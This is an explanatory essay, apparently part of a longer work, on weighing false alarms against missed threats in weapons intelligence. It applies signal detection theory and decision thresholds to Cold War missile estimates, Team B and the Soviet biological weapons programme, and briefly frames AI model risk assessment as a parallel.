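# The costs of false alarms and missed threats in assessing weapons and AI hazards

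## The two errors and how their costs set the threshold for action

Governments usually have to judge whether other states have or are building nuclear, chemical or biological weapons while the evidence is still incomplete. They can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or overreading, is seeing a weapon or programme that does not exist, or thinking one is larger than it is. A miss, or underreading, is failing to see a real one, or thinking it is smaller than it is. Companies that develop AI models, and the government institutes and outside evaluators that test the models, now face a similar judgment about whether a new model could cause serious harm. A company may have to decide whether to restrict a model before the tests have settled the matter.

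Better evidence reduces both errors, but with the same evidence, assessors can reduce one only by increasing the other. If they demand more proof before raising an alarm, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real threats. How much proof they should demand depends on how much harm each error would do, and can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### Who makes the judgment, and about what

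In the United States the most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' joint written judgment on a question. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes a participant who described estimates as judgments about the likely course of events, not predictions. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an estimate of that country's nuclear programme, describes the procedure. A senior officer circulates terms of reference, one or more analysts write a draft, and representatives of the agencies go through it line by line and assign a level of confidence to each main judgment. The heads of the agencies then approve the text. The process normally takes at least several months. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, report that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments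 with the Council in 2025, which left decision-makers with fewer joint judgments, and that it has since resumed work on some.

Britain's counterpart is the Joint Intelligence Committee, where senior officials from across government review and endorse assessments for ministers. The Joint Intelligence Organisation usually drafts the assessments. The committee's earlier terms of reference also made its chairman responsible for ensuring that it carried out its "monitoring and warning role", which is in effect a duty to avoid missing threats.

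Both bodies have to assess a foreign state's capability and its intent. Capability is what the state could build with the people, plants and materials it has. Intent is what its leaders want or have decided. Intent is usually harder to judge, because only a few people may know it and it can change within hours. The Iran estimate looked ten years ahead, a span better suited, according to its scope note, to estimating capabilities than intentions. The agencies had high confidence that Iran could eventually produce nuclear weapons if it decided to, but they did not know whether it currently intended to.

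Much of the relevant equipment has civilian uses, so an assessor can have accurate information about every centrifuge in a state and still misjudge whether the state intends to build a weapon. An assessor who assumes that a state intends to do whatever it can will rarely miss a weapons programme, but will raise many false alarms about states that built the capacity and never used it to make weapons.

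### Skill and threshold

Signal detection theory, the standard tool for thinking about the two errors, grew out of the problem of spotting aircraft on radar in the Second World War. McClelland applied it to intelligence work in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (2011). A "signal" is what the analyst is looking for, such as a weapons programme, and "noise" is anything harmless that might resemble it. The signal is either present or absent, and the analyst either reports it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

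| | The threat is real | There is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors raise an alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| Assessors stay silent | Miss | Correct silence |

The evidence itself comes in degrees. A photograph may look a little like a reactor, or a lot like one, and at some point the analyst has to decide that it looks enough like one to tell somebody. Two numbers describe the results over many cases. The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set one off. (It is easy to misread the second number as the share of alarms that turn out false. That is a different quantity, and often a much larger one.)

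Suppose that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve among states with a programme and another bell curve, equally wide, among states without one. Suppose too that the averages of the two curves lie two standard deviations apart. The curves overlap, so some innocent states look worse than some guilty ones, and no cut-off sorts them perfectly. Three analysts who see exactly the same evidence but choose different cut-offs would get these results:

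| Cut-off | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 50% | 2% |
| Middling | 84% | 16% |
| Lenient | 98% | 50% |

Plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off and the points form a curve, which engineers named the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. Pure guesswork gives a straight diagonal, on which the two rates are always equal. The further a curve bows above that diagonal, the better the analyst can tell threats from noise. The usual measure of this skill is

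$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. All three rows of the table give a *d′* of 2, the distance between the two averages. The lenient analyst catches nearly every programme and accuses half the innocent states, and is exactly as skilled as the demanding one, who misses half the programmes. They differ only in which error they would rather make.

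A single false alarm doesn't show investigators whether the analysts misread the evidence or read it well and deliberately set a low threshold for raising the alarm. Better sources or training would reduce both errors, whereas an order to be more careful about accusations only raises the threshold, so analysts raise fewer false alarms but miss more threats. McClelland cites experiments in which people shifted their thresholds as the costs of the errors changed, and he suspects that one well-publicised error pushes an agency towards the opposite error.

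In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns collected published values from other fields of *d′*, a measure of skill at telling threats from harmless cases. Tornado forecasts score about 1.0 and lie detectors mostly between 1.5 and 2.3, and values of 3 or more are rare. If threats and harmless cases are equally common, an assessor with a *d′* of 1 who weights the two errors equally misjudges about 30% of the threats and 30% of the harmless cases. Weapons intelligence has no comparable public score. McClelland complains that forecasters in general are reluctant to keep scorecards, or at least to publish them, and he makes no exception for intelligence agencies.

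### Deriving the threshold

Skill says nothing about where the cut-off ought to go. For that one needs the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, and consider one particular response to it. Let *F* be the extra loss from acting when there is no threat, compared with having left matters alone. Let *M* be the extra loss from failing to act when the threat is real, compared with having acted. Acting carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, because it is a mistake only if there is no threat. Holding back carries an expected loss of *pM*. Acting is therefore the better choice when

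$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends only on the response's cost ratio, *M* divided by *F*, and falls as that ratio rises.

Medical researchers worked out the same formula decades ago. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give this threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. *B* corresponds to *M* and *H* to *F*.

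Suppose a state may have a secret weapons programme, and the possible responses are inspections and war. Inspecting an innocent state costs some money and causes some ill will, while failing to inspect a guilty one lets the programme continue unseen. If *F* = 1 and *M* = 9, the threshold is 1/10, so inspections are justified at any probability above 10%. A war based on a false accusation kills many people, and even if the accusation is true, war may only delay the programme by a few years. If *F* = 9 and *M* = 1 for war, in units that need not match those used for inspections, the threshold is 9/10. A probability of 40% therefore justifies inspections but is far too low to justify war.

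Whether the evidence is strong enough depends on the action it is meant to justify. Two ministers can agree on the 40% estimate and still disagree about bombing because they weigh the two errors differently. Two others can both vote for inspections even though one puts the probability at 15% and the other at 80%. Thresholds vary in medicine too. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* notes that doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

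*M* covers only the loss that the action would have prevented. If air strikes would delay a bomb by two years, *M* is the value of those two years minus the harm that the strikes do even when the accusation is correct. Using the full loss from a nuclear attack instead would push the threshold for almost any response close to zero.

The journalist Ron Suskind, reading from his book on PBS, described a briefing two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 about Pakistani scientists who might be helping al-Qaida get a nuclear weapon. Dick Cheney, then US vice-president, said that if there was a 1% chance of this, the government had to respond as if it were certain. A threshold of 1% implies a cost ratio of 99. That ratio is easy to defend for tapping a scientist's telephone, but an invasion would meet it only if the war's benefit if the accusation is true were at least 99 times its harm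 if the accusation is false. Cheney's remark did not specify a response, though the formula gives a separate threshold for each one.

A state can act on evidence well short of certainty without being reckless. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) use a model of arms investment to show that peace holds when each side can see perfectly what the other is building, because the threat of a preventive war deters the build-up. A state that can hide the work may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rivals can stop it. Its rivals know this and may strike without conclusive evidence, because if they waited for proof, they might get it only once the weapon existed.

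Inspections are also useful because they change *p*, an effect the simple formula leaves out. Pauker and Kassirer accounted for this effect for medical tests by deriving two thresholds. A doctor should do nothing if *p* is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and order a test and act on the result if it is in between. An inspection works as that kind of test if the inspectors can get to the right places and there is time to wait for them. The middle range shrinks when the suspect state can stall until the weapon is finished.

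### Where the fear of a miss belongs

In the formula, the costs appear only in the threshold, and the probability should reflect only the evidence. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the model fails in medicine when the same outcome affects both the probability of disease and the value of treating it, because the doctor then counts that outcome twice. Intelligence analysts can easily make a similar mistake.

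Suppose the evidence supports a 5% probability of a threat. The analysts fear a miss, so they report 15%. The minister also fears a miss and has already set a low threshold of 10% for sending inspectors, so the report leads the minister to send them. Acting at a real probability of 5% makes sense only if a miss costs at least 19 times as much as a false alarm, but the minister thinks it costs 9 times as much. Although nobody lied, the fear of a miss was counted twice, once in the analysts' estimate and once in the minister's threshold.

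A worst-case estimate can do the same damage if a reader mistakes it for the analysts' best guess. It describes the most dangerous plausible situation rather than the most likely one, and a military planner can sensibly ask for it. McClelland connects the habit of worst-case estimating with the military origins of the US agencies, where people thought it better to overestimate an adversary than to underestimate one.

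### Base rates

How far anyone should believe an alarm depends on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that are real threats. Suppose 4 of 40 states have secret programmes, and analysts have a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. On average, they will detect 3.6 of the 4 programmes and wrongly accuse 3.6 of the 36 innocent states. Half of their alarms will be false, even though the analysts are very good, because there are nine times as many innocent states as states with programmes.

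The effect is stronger when threats are rarer. McClelland gives the example of a company that tests 1,000 employees for drugs, 2% of whom are users. The test has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 19 users and 49 non-users, so someone who tests positive has only a 28% chance of being a user.

Low base rates also make the share of correct judgments a poor measure of an analyst's performance. In the 40-state example, the analysts judge 36 states correctly on average, or 90%. Someone who declared all 40 innocent without looking at any evidence would also judge 36 correctly, but would miss every programme.

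The base rate depends on which cases go into the pool. If earlier work had narrowed the 40 states to 8 serious suspects, including all 4 guilty ones, the same analysts would raise on average 3.6 true alarms and 0.4 false ones, so nine alarms in ten would be true. A suspicious photograph of a state with a known history of secret work therefore deserves more belief than the same photograph of a state picked at random. The higher rate of true alarms holds only if the analysts do not use the same evidence both to choose the suspects and to judge them.

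Scurich and colleagues give a rule for airport screening that combines base rates with costs. Applied to weapons, it sets how many times more likely the evidence must be if the threat is real than if it is not. This ratio must be at least *F*/*M* multiplied by the number of harmless cases per real one. With 36 innocent states and 4 guilty ones, there are 9 harmless cases per real one. For inspections, the required ratio is 1/9 × 9 = 1, so any evidence that leans towards guilt is enough. For war, it is 9 × 9 = 81. An alarm from the analysts above is nine times more likely for a guilty state than for an innocent one (90% against 10%), which is more than enough for inspections but far too little for war. The calculation takes the costs as given, but Scurich and colleagues call the choice of an acceptable trade-off between the errors "an inherently subjective value judgment".

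### Likelihood and confidence

The *p* in the formula is the likelihood that a statement is true. Intelligence estimates also include a level of confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence behind that likelihood, and readers often confuse the two. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) illustrates the difference with a coin, where an analyst should be highly confident that the chance of heads is one in two. Looking at the coin more closely would not change that figure. An analyst might also give a 50% chance that a building holds centrifuges on the word of one defector, but a single new photograph could move that to 5% or 95%. The threshold formula treats both estimates as 50%, although in the second case it is worth considerable effort to get the photograph before doing anything irreversible.

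The 2007 Iran estimate defined probability and confidence separately on its opening pages but then conflated them. Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 19 places in its key judgments where "confidence" was used in place of a probability, and none where a judgment included both. For instance, the agencies had moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme by mid-2007. Friedman and Zeckhauser could not tell whether this meant the chance that Iran was pursuing a weapon was closer to 20% or 60%. A response with a threshold between those figures would be justified at 60% but not at 20%.

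Older estimates were no more precise. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that only 16 of 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994 expressed any probability in numbers, even counting loose phrases such as "close to even". In 200 of the 379, the agencies examined a single possibility and did not explain any alternative.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, has since tightened the rules. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) assigns percentage ranges to seven grades of likelihood, so "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%. It also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But a paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), which draws on information up to April 2019, found that agencies still applied different criteria for confidence and that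 analysts and their readers were still confused about what it meant.

In the 2007 estimate, the phrase "we cannot rule out" reflects an event's consequences as well as its probability. The agencies reserved it for improbable events whose consequences are such that "it warrants mentioning". They used it for the possibility that Iran had bought a finished bomb, or the material for one, from abroad. Used as defined, the phrase is a fair warning about something unlikely and terrible, but a hurried reader may think the agencies half believe it happened.

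### Why the costs are hard to measure

History is little help in estimating the cost of a false alarm (*F*) or of a missed threat (*M*). Each is the difference between what happens if people act and what happens if they don't, and only one of those outcomes ever occurs. After a war, for example, people can count the dead, but they can't observe what the enemy would have done if left alone.

Misses can also be harder to discover than false alarms. A false alarm that leads to an invasion tends to be found out, because the invaders can then search the country. But if a state secretly builds a weapon, never uses it and later dismantles it, the miss may never be discovered, and the analysts who cleared that state will appear to have been right. A tally of known errors will therefore leave out some misses, and anyone who uses it to set the threshold for action will set the threshold too high.

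Successful action can also make a real threat look like a false alarm. The agencies judged in 2007, with high confidence, that Iran had run a nuclear weapons programme until the autumn of 2003 and had then halted it, mainly in response to outside pressure and the exposure of its undeclared nuclear work. If they were right, an investigator looking for an active programme in 2005 would have found none. The earlier alarm would have looked false, even though the threat had been real and the response to the alarm had helped to remove it. To distinguish a threat that had been removed from one that had never existed, the investigator would need evidence of what Iran had been doing before the halt, and a state in that position has reason to destroy such evidence.

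When an agency is right not to raise an alarm, there is hardly any record of its success. McClelland observes that nobody gives the US agencies credit for the countries without such weapons that the United States did not invade. His method of scoring the agencies works only if the truth eventually comes out about every case, including those where they raised no alarm. To check its own threshold, an agency would have to go back to the states it had cleared and find out whether it was right, using people and satellites it could otherwise use on current suspects.

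## Soviet bombers and missiles: why overestimating seemed the safer error

During the Cold War, US intelligence agencies gave their highest priority to judging Soviet military power, especially how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union could deliver to the United States. In the 1950s they had few ways to count these weapons. They relied on radar stations in Turkey, German scientists who had come home from Soviet projects and a few defectors, and filled the gaps with assumptions about what Soviet planners must want. When they had to guess, they often deliberately guessed high.

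Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter in a CIA history of the agency's Cold War analysis, that analysts thought an underestimate could bring disaster and defeat, while an overestimate would "only bring over insurance". In the threshold formula, this amounts to setting *M* at the loss of a war and *F* at the price of some surplus weapons, which makes the cost ratio enormous and puts the threshold close to zero.

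Garthoff argues that it was for policymakers to decide whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, but that nobody ever asked them directly and analysts sometimes made the choice themselves by hedging their numbers. Policymakers hedged too, which risked counting the fear of missing a threat twice. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara (1967), said in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech in San Francisco, that "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case".

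### The bomber gap and the missile gap

From 1955 to 1957 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would build 700 to 800 heavy bombers, which could reach the United States. The forecasts caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap". According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers.

The agencies knew little about Soviet aircraft production, and they assumed that Soviet planners wanted what American planners would have wanted. An American planner with too few long-range bombers would have bought tankers to refuel the shorter-range ones in flight. In 1954 the agencies therefore estimated that the Soviet air force would have 850 tankers by 1959, although it had no experience of refuelling in the air. It acquired no more than about 70. The CIA at first accepted the Air Force's bomber forecasts, but its analysts then used photographs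 from U-2 spy planes to study Soviet aircraft factories, and by 1958 they had reduced the estimated bomber gap.

By then the agencies were worrying about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Until early 1957 they had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. The agencies then brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959, which Garthoff calls a somewhat panicked reaction. That December they forecast 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had four in 1961.

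The agencies disagreed widely about the same evidence. In 1958 and 1959, for instance, the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period. Air Force intelligence concluded that the missile worked and was already being deployed rapidly. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly thought the engineers had run into trouble. In June 1961 the Air Force still forecast up to 1,150 ICBMs by mid-1965, while the main estimate, which followed the CIA, put the figure at up to 400 by mid-1964. Army and Navy intelligence consistently gave lower figures. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that the missile gap became a prominent election issue and that he learned only later that the Air Force and the CIA had produced different estimates.

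The Air Force probably had other reasons for its high numbers besides fear of missing a threat. It operated the US bombers and ICBMs, and a high estimate of Soviet forces helped to justify its programmes. Garthoff says the heads of service intelligence took a keen interest in estimates that affected their own services. The Air Force also took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the other agencies did. In 1960 it rejected their judgment that Soviet forces existed mainly to deter an attack, and that December it warned of a critical 24 months in which Soviet leaders might make the United States choose between war and backing down. A crisis did come in 1962, over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but Garthoff attributes it to Soviet weakness, and the Soviet Union backed down.

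Satellite photographs largely settled the argument about missiles in 1961 by showing that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of its bulky first ICBM, the SS-6. Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile. The agencies cut their forecasts sharply that September.

The agencies overestimated the Soviet threat to the United States but underestimated the threat to its allies. In 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to stop at 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. It eventually built 709. They also expected about 700 medium bombers by 1958, but by 1960 there were more than twice as many. In his 1974 article *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Albert Wohlstetter calculated that the underestimate of these shorter-range missiles for 1963 roughly cancelled out the overestimate of ICBMs.

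### What the extra insurance cost

McNamara said in his 1967 San Francisco speech that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The part of this force on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. He said 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Some of the rest were needed in case a surprise attack destroyed weapons on the ground, but this was still a large margin.

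It is much harder to say how much of that force the United States built because of the overestimates. It added 1,060 missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967, after photographs had shown that the missile gap did not exist. Garthoff, who does not defend the high estimates, concedes that the United States generally did not tailor its forces to match Soviet ones. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA who commented on Garthoff's chapter, doubted that the agency's military intelligence had much influence on US policy.

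Wohlstetter argued that an overestimate can even discourage spending. If a rival seems able to overwhelm any defence, there is little point in building one, and McNamara used that argument against a large anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. Wohlstetter also noted that US spending on strategic forces stayed at a high plateau from 1956 to 1961 and then fell almost continuously. That is good evidence against an arms race that accelerates without limit. But the plateau covers almost exactly the years of the bomber and missile gaps, so the overestimates may have kept spending high while they lasted.

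Officials could use an ambiguous sighting to argue for a new weapon. According to State Department historians, US intelligence could not tell at first whether a Soviet defensive system called Tallinn was meant to shoot down aircraft, missiles or both. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, cited it as a reason to fully develop an American anti-ballistic missile system. Further intelligence showed that Tallinn was weak and posed no major threat to the US ability to retaliate.

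Garthoff's more fundamental objection to the insurance argument is that the analysts treated Soviet forces as fixed, when the Soviet Union decided what to build partly in response to what the United States was building. Buying too much fire insurance does not normally make a fire more likely, but a country that responds to an imaginary missile force by building a real one may give its rival a reason to build more missiles. In that case, *F* includes part of the danger that the overestimate was meant to guard against.

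The timing fits this account. The Soviet Union added 1,050 missiles and bombers in the five years from 1968, almost exactly what the United States had added in the previous five. That does not prove that one build-up caused the other. Soviet leaders also wanted political equality with the United States, and Stephen Rosen, another commentator on Garthoff's chapter, thought that much of the wider Soviet military build-up was aimed at China. Soviet analysts also made worst-case assumptions, always expecting the West to start any war. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert for a surprise nuclear attack by NATO, and its alarm peaked in late 1983. Each side could see preparation for an attack in forces that the other regarded as insurance.

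### When the forecasts ran low

Satellites could count the missiles that existed, but not those that Soviet leaders would order later. From the early 1960s the agencies were generally accurate about current forces, and for several years their forecasts were far too low. Garthoff gives these figures for ICBMs:

| Estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
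| August 1960 | up to 700 by mid-1963 | 209 at most |
| June 1961 | up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 at most |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Wohlstetter first made this reversal public. Many writers on the arms race assumed that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces, so he tested the claim. He collected every long-term forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers from the defence secretary's annual reports to Congress between 1962 and 1972, including newly declassified figures, and found 51 that he could check. He preferred these reports to the intelligence estimates because they gave precise numbers and because any exaggeration should have shown up in them. The secretary used the reports to justify his budget and said that his high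 figures were above the highest in the estimates.

Each forecast gave a range. In 51 cases, the bottom of the range never exceeded the actual number, the middle exceeded it twice, and the top exceeded it nine times. For ICBMs, the middle of the range averaged 67% of the true figure. That percentage makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the totals included missiles that the Soviet Union had already built or started. When Wohlstetter looked only at the additions, the Soviet Union had built three times as many new ICBMs as the middle forecast and twice as many submarine missiles.

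He gave two explanations. First, the missile gap had been a public embarrassment, and an exposed error encourages a swing to the opposite extreme. Second, American strategists believed that a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, so they assumed Soviet leaders thought so too. Garthoff reports that no one dissented from the 1964 estimate that the Soviet Union would not try to match the US total. He finds this hard to understand, since the United States also cared mainly about deterrence, yet had chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. The Air Force dissented in 1966 and was right, though its earlier forecast of 600 to 900 ICBMs for 1970 had also been much too low.

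Wohlstetter's numbers are sound, but they support a narrower conclusion than some readers drew. His sample starts in 1962, just after the missile gap ended. His 51 forecasts also overlap, so a single misjudgment about Soviet plans could make several years of forecasts wrong. Wohlstetter himself concluded that officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate and sometimes get it right. Garthoff, looking at the whole Cold War, treats the low ICBM forecasts of 1963 to 1968 as a notable exception to a persistent tendency to overestimate.

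The underestimates also test the insurance argument, since they were the error that was supposed to bring disaster, and no disaster followed. According to Garthoff, the estimates regularly stated, without dissent from any agency, that Soviet leaders never had forces that could make them confident of surviving and winning a nuclear war. The United States may have been safe partly because it already had so many weapons, in which case the earlier insurance was useful. Still, when the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert, failing to foresee several hundred Soviet missiles did far less harm than losing a war would have, so the analysts had set *M* much too high.

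The low forecasts did do some harm. In a statement attached to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan held them partly responsible for a weak US position in arms negotiations. The forecasts also damaged the agencies' reputation, which their critics soon exploited.

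### Team B

Pulcini (2022) recounts in *Breaking the ONE* that Wohlstetter's article started a broad debate inside the intelligence agencies. General Daniel Graham, the new head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, formally asked the administration to address the faults in the estimates. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that reviewed the agencies' work, was already dissatisfied. At about the same time, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%, which made its earlier work look even worse.

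In August 1975 the board proposed that outside experts examine the same secret data and see whether they reached the same conclusions. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, resisted and instead offered a review of the CIA's own record. A former board official recalled that the review was so damning that Colby's successor, George Bush, had no choice but to accept the experiment. In 1976 Bush set up three outside teams. Two examined technical questions about Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third, which became famous as "Team B", examined Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it, and Graham was a member.

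Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, recalls asking officials whether his group should judge between competing views or argue for one. They told him that if he disagreed with the official estimate, he should make as strong a case as he could. This is a reasonable way to expose weak arguments, but it produces a case for one side rather than a best estimate.

The brief argued that the CIA's analysts were "mirror-imaging", or attributing American ideas to Soviet leaders. American doctrine held that nobody could win a nuclear war and that the weapons' only use was to deter one. According to Pipes, the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders agreed, and ignored Soviet military journals that discussed how to win. He compares this to judging a man who buys a knife without asking whether he is a chef or the leader of a street gang. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders might well expect to gain enough military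 superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

The Senate committee found that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical intelligence, but that the choice of members had determined the outcome in advance. Moynihan replied that a team meant to find out why the estimates had been too low naturally consisted of people who thought so. He said a similar exercise in 1962 might have used sceptics of the missile gap. Senator Gary Hart saw the exercise as a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker, and objected to basing the estimate mainly on a worst-case analysis. The committee declined to say which side was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop thought this made no sense, because an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy.

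### Which judgments held up

Garthoff later compared Team B's report with what the Soviet Union actually did. Its specific warnings did badly:

| Team B's judgment in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | 235 |
| A mobile ABM system | The Soviet Union fielded none |
| Possible conversion of SS-20 missiles into ICBMs | The Soviet Union converted none |
| No sign that the economy was restraining strategic forces, or soon would | Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending, and kept it slow for nine years |
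| Possible Soviet confidence, within ten years, in challenging the West by force | By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking radical disarmament |

Team B also overestimated the accuracy of the largest Soviet ICBMs. US intelligence had found no sign that the Soviets had new ways of detecting submarines without sound, and Team B treated this lack of evidence as ominous. It reversed the burden of proof by presuming that the capability existed until someone disproved it, and it did not count finding nothing as disproof.

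The charge of mirror-imaging held up much better. Garthoff says virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong, but his chapter blames mirror-imaging for the imaginary tankers and for the failure to foresee the missiles aimed at Europe. An internal review held by the CIA, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, supported much of the criticism. It agreed that the agencies made too little effort to understand the motives behind Soviet military policy, though it called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic". NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), a reprint of extracts from the report, argues that some of the faults the report identified still affect US assessments.

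But mirror-imaging can produce errors in either direction. It had led analysts to overestimate the number of Soviet tankers in the 1950s and underestimate the number of ICBMs in the 1960s, so finding it in an estimate was no reason to assume that the threat was greater than estimated. Even if Soviet leaders thought differently from Americans, they did not necessarily expect to win a nuclear war. Rosen's weaker claim, that they considered superiority worth a great deal of money, is easier to reconcile with the forces they built. Garthoff knows of no evidence that they ever believed they could attain the superiority needed to win such a war, though he accepts that nobody can fully settle the question.

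Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates, but the forecasts in them rose anyway. Soviet missile tests in 1977 and 1978 went better than the intelligence agencies had expected. The agencies then overestimated the missiles' accuracy, perhaps partly to make up for having underestimated it before. By 1978 they expected US land-based missiles to be vulnerable to a first strike by 1980 or 1981. They corrected the accuracy figures a few years later and moved the date to the early 1990s. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest forecast of Soviet warheads was above the number deployed.

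In 1982 CIA analysts noticed that the forecast for each weapon could look reasonable on its own, but building all the forecast weapons would have required a massive and unlikely increase in Soviet spending. They could not tell which programmes Soviet leaders would cut, so they did not know which forecasts to lower. In 1986 the head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote explaining the problem. The official estimate went out without it, and the forecasts of new weapons in later estimates were still too high in 1988.

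## Soviet biological weapons: a missed programme and a disputed accusation

In the early 1980s, US intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet missile forces but underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest in history. In the same years, the US government accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies with a toxin weapon, an accusation that was probably false. The agencies therefore missed a threat and probably raised a false alarm about the same country and nearly the same kind of weapon.

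Biological weapons spread disease with bacteria or viruses, and toxin weapons use poisons that living things produce. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans both. Leitenberg (2014) explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States and the Soviet Union removed the ban on research and the system of on-site inspections from the British draft of the treaty. The treaty came into force in March 1975 without giving its members the right to inspect one another.

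### A programme under civilian cover

Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the treaty. They wanted to use genetic engineering, then very new, to make germs deadlier, hardier and more difficult to treat. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as civilian.

By Leitenberg's count, the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 history, puts the staff at 65,000. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems. It also kept at least seven or eight factories on standby, which together could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Ken Alibek, a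 deputy director of Biopreparat who defected to the United States in 1992, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

The broad outline of the programme is well established, since several senior defectors gave matching accounts. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, the 2012 history also draws on Communist Party papers and declassified Western documents. How the Soviet Union meant to use the weapons is much less certain. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the military's records are still secret and that none of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had clearance to see war plans. Alibek writes that the stockpiles were for use against the United States and its allies. But Leitenberg found that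 Soviet sprayers and bomblets could not reach any part of the continental United States except Alaska, and found no evidence of a biological warhead for a long-range missile. He concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China.

A Soviet false alarm may have helped start the expansion. Zilinskas thinks General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, probably told sceptical colleagues that the United States had only pretended to give up biological weapons in 1969 and had moved the work to companies and universities. The FBI and the US Army, which were feeding false information to Soviet intelligence, spread a similar story after November 1969, using a double agent to claim that the American programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

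Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. He adds that the Communist Party papers never mention the deception, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are poor evidence about a decision made in 1971.

### What the agencies knew

US intelligence only partly missed the Soviet programme. In the CIA's *New Directions in Soviet BCW Agent Development and Their Implications* (1984), a joint estimate on biological and chemical warfare (BCW), US agencies judged that the Soviet Union had added genetic engineering to its weapons research over the previous decade. They warned that the Soviets could probably begin large-scale production within days or weeks, so even inspectors might not detect it in time.

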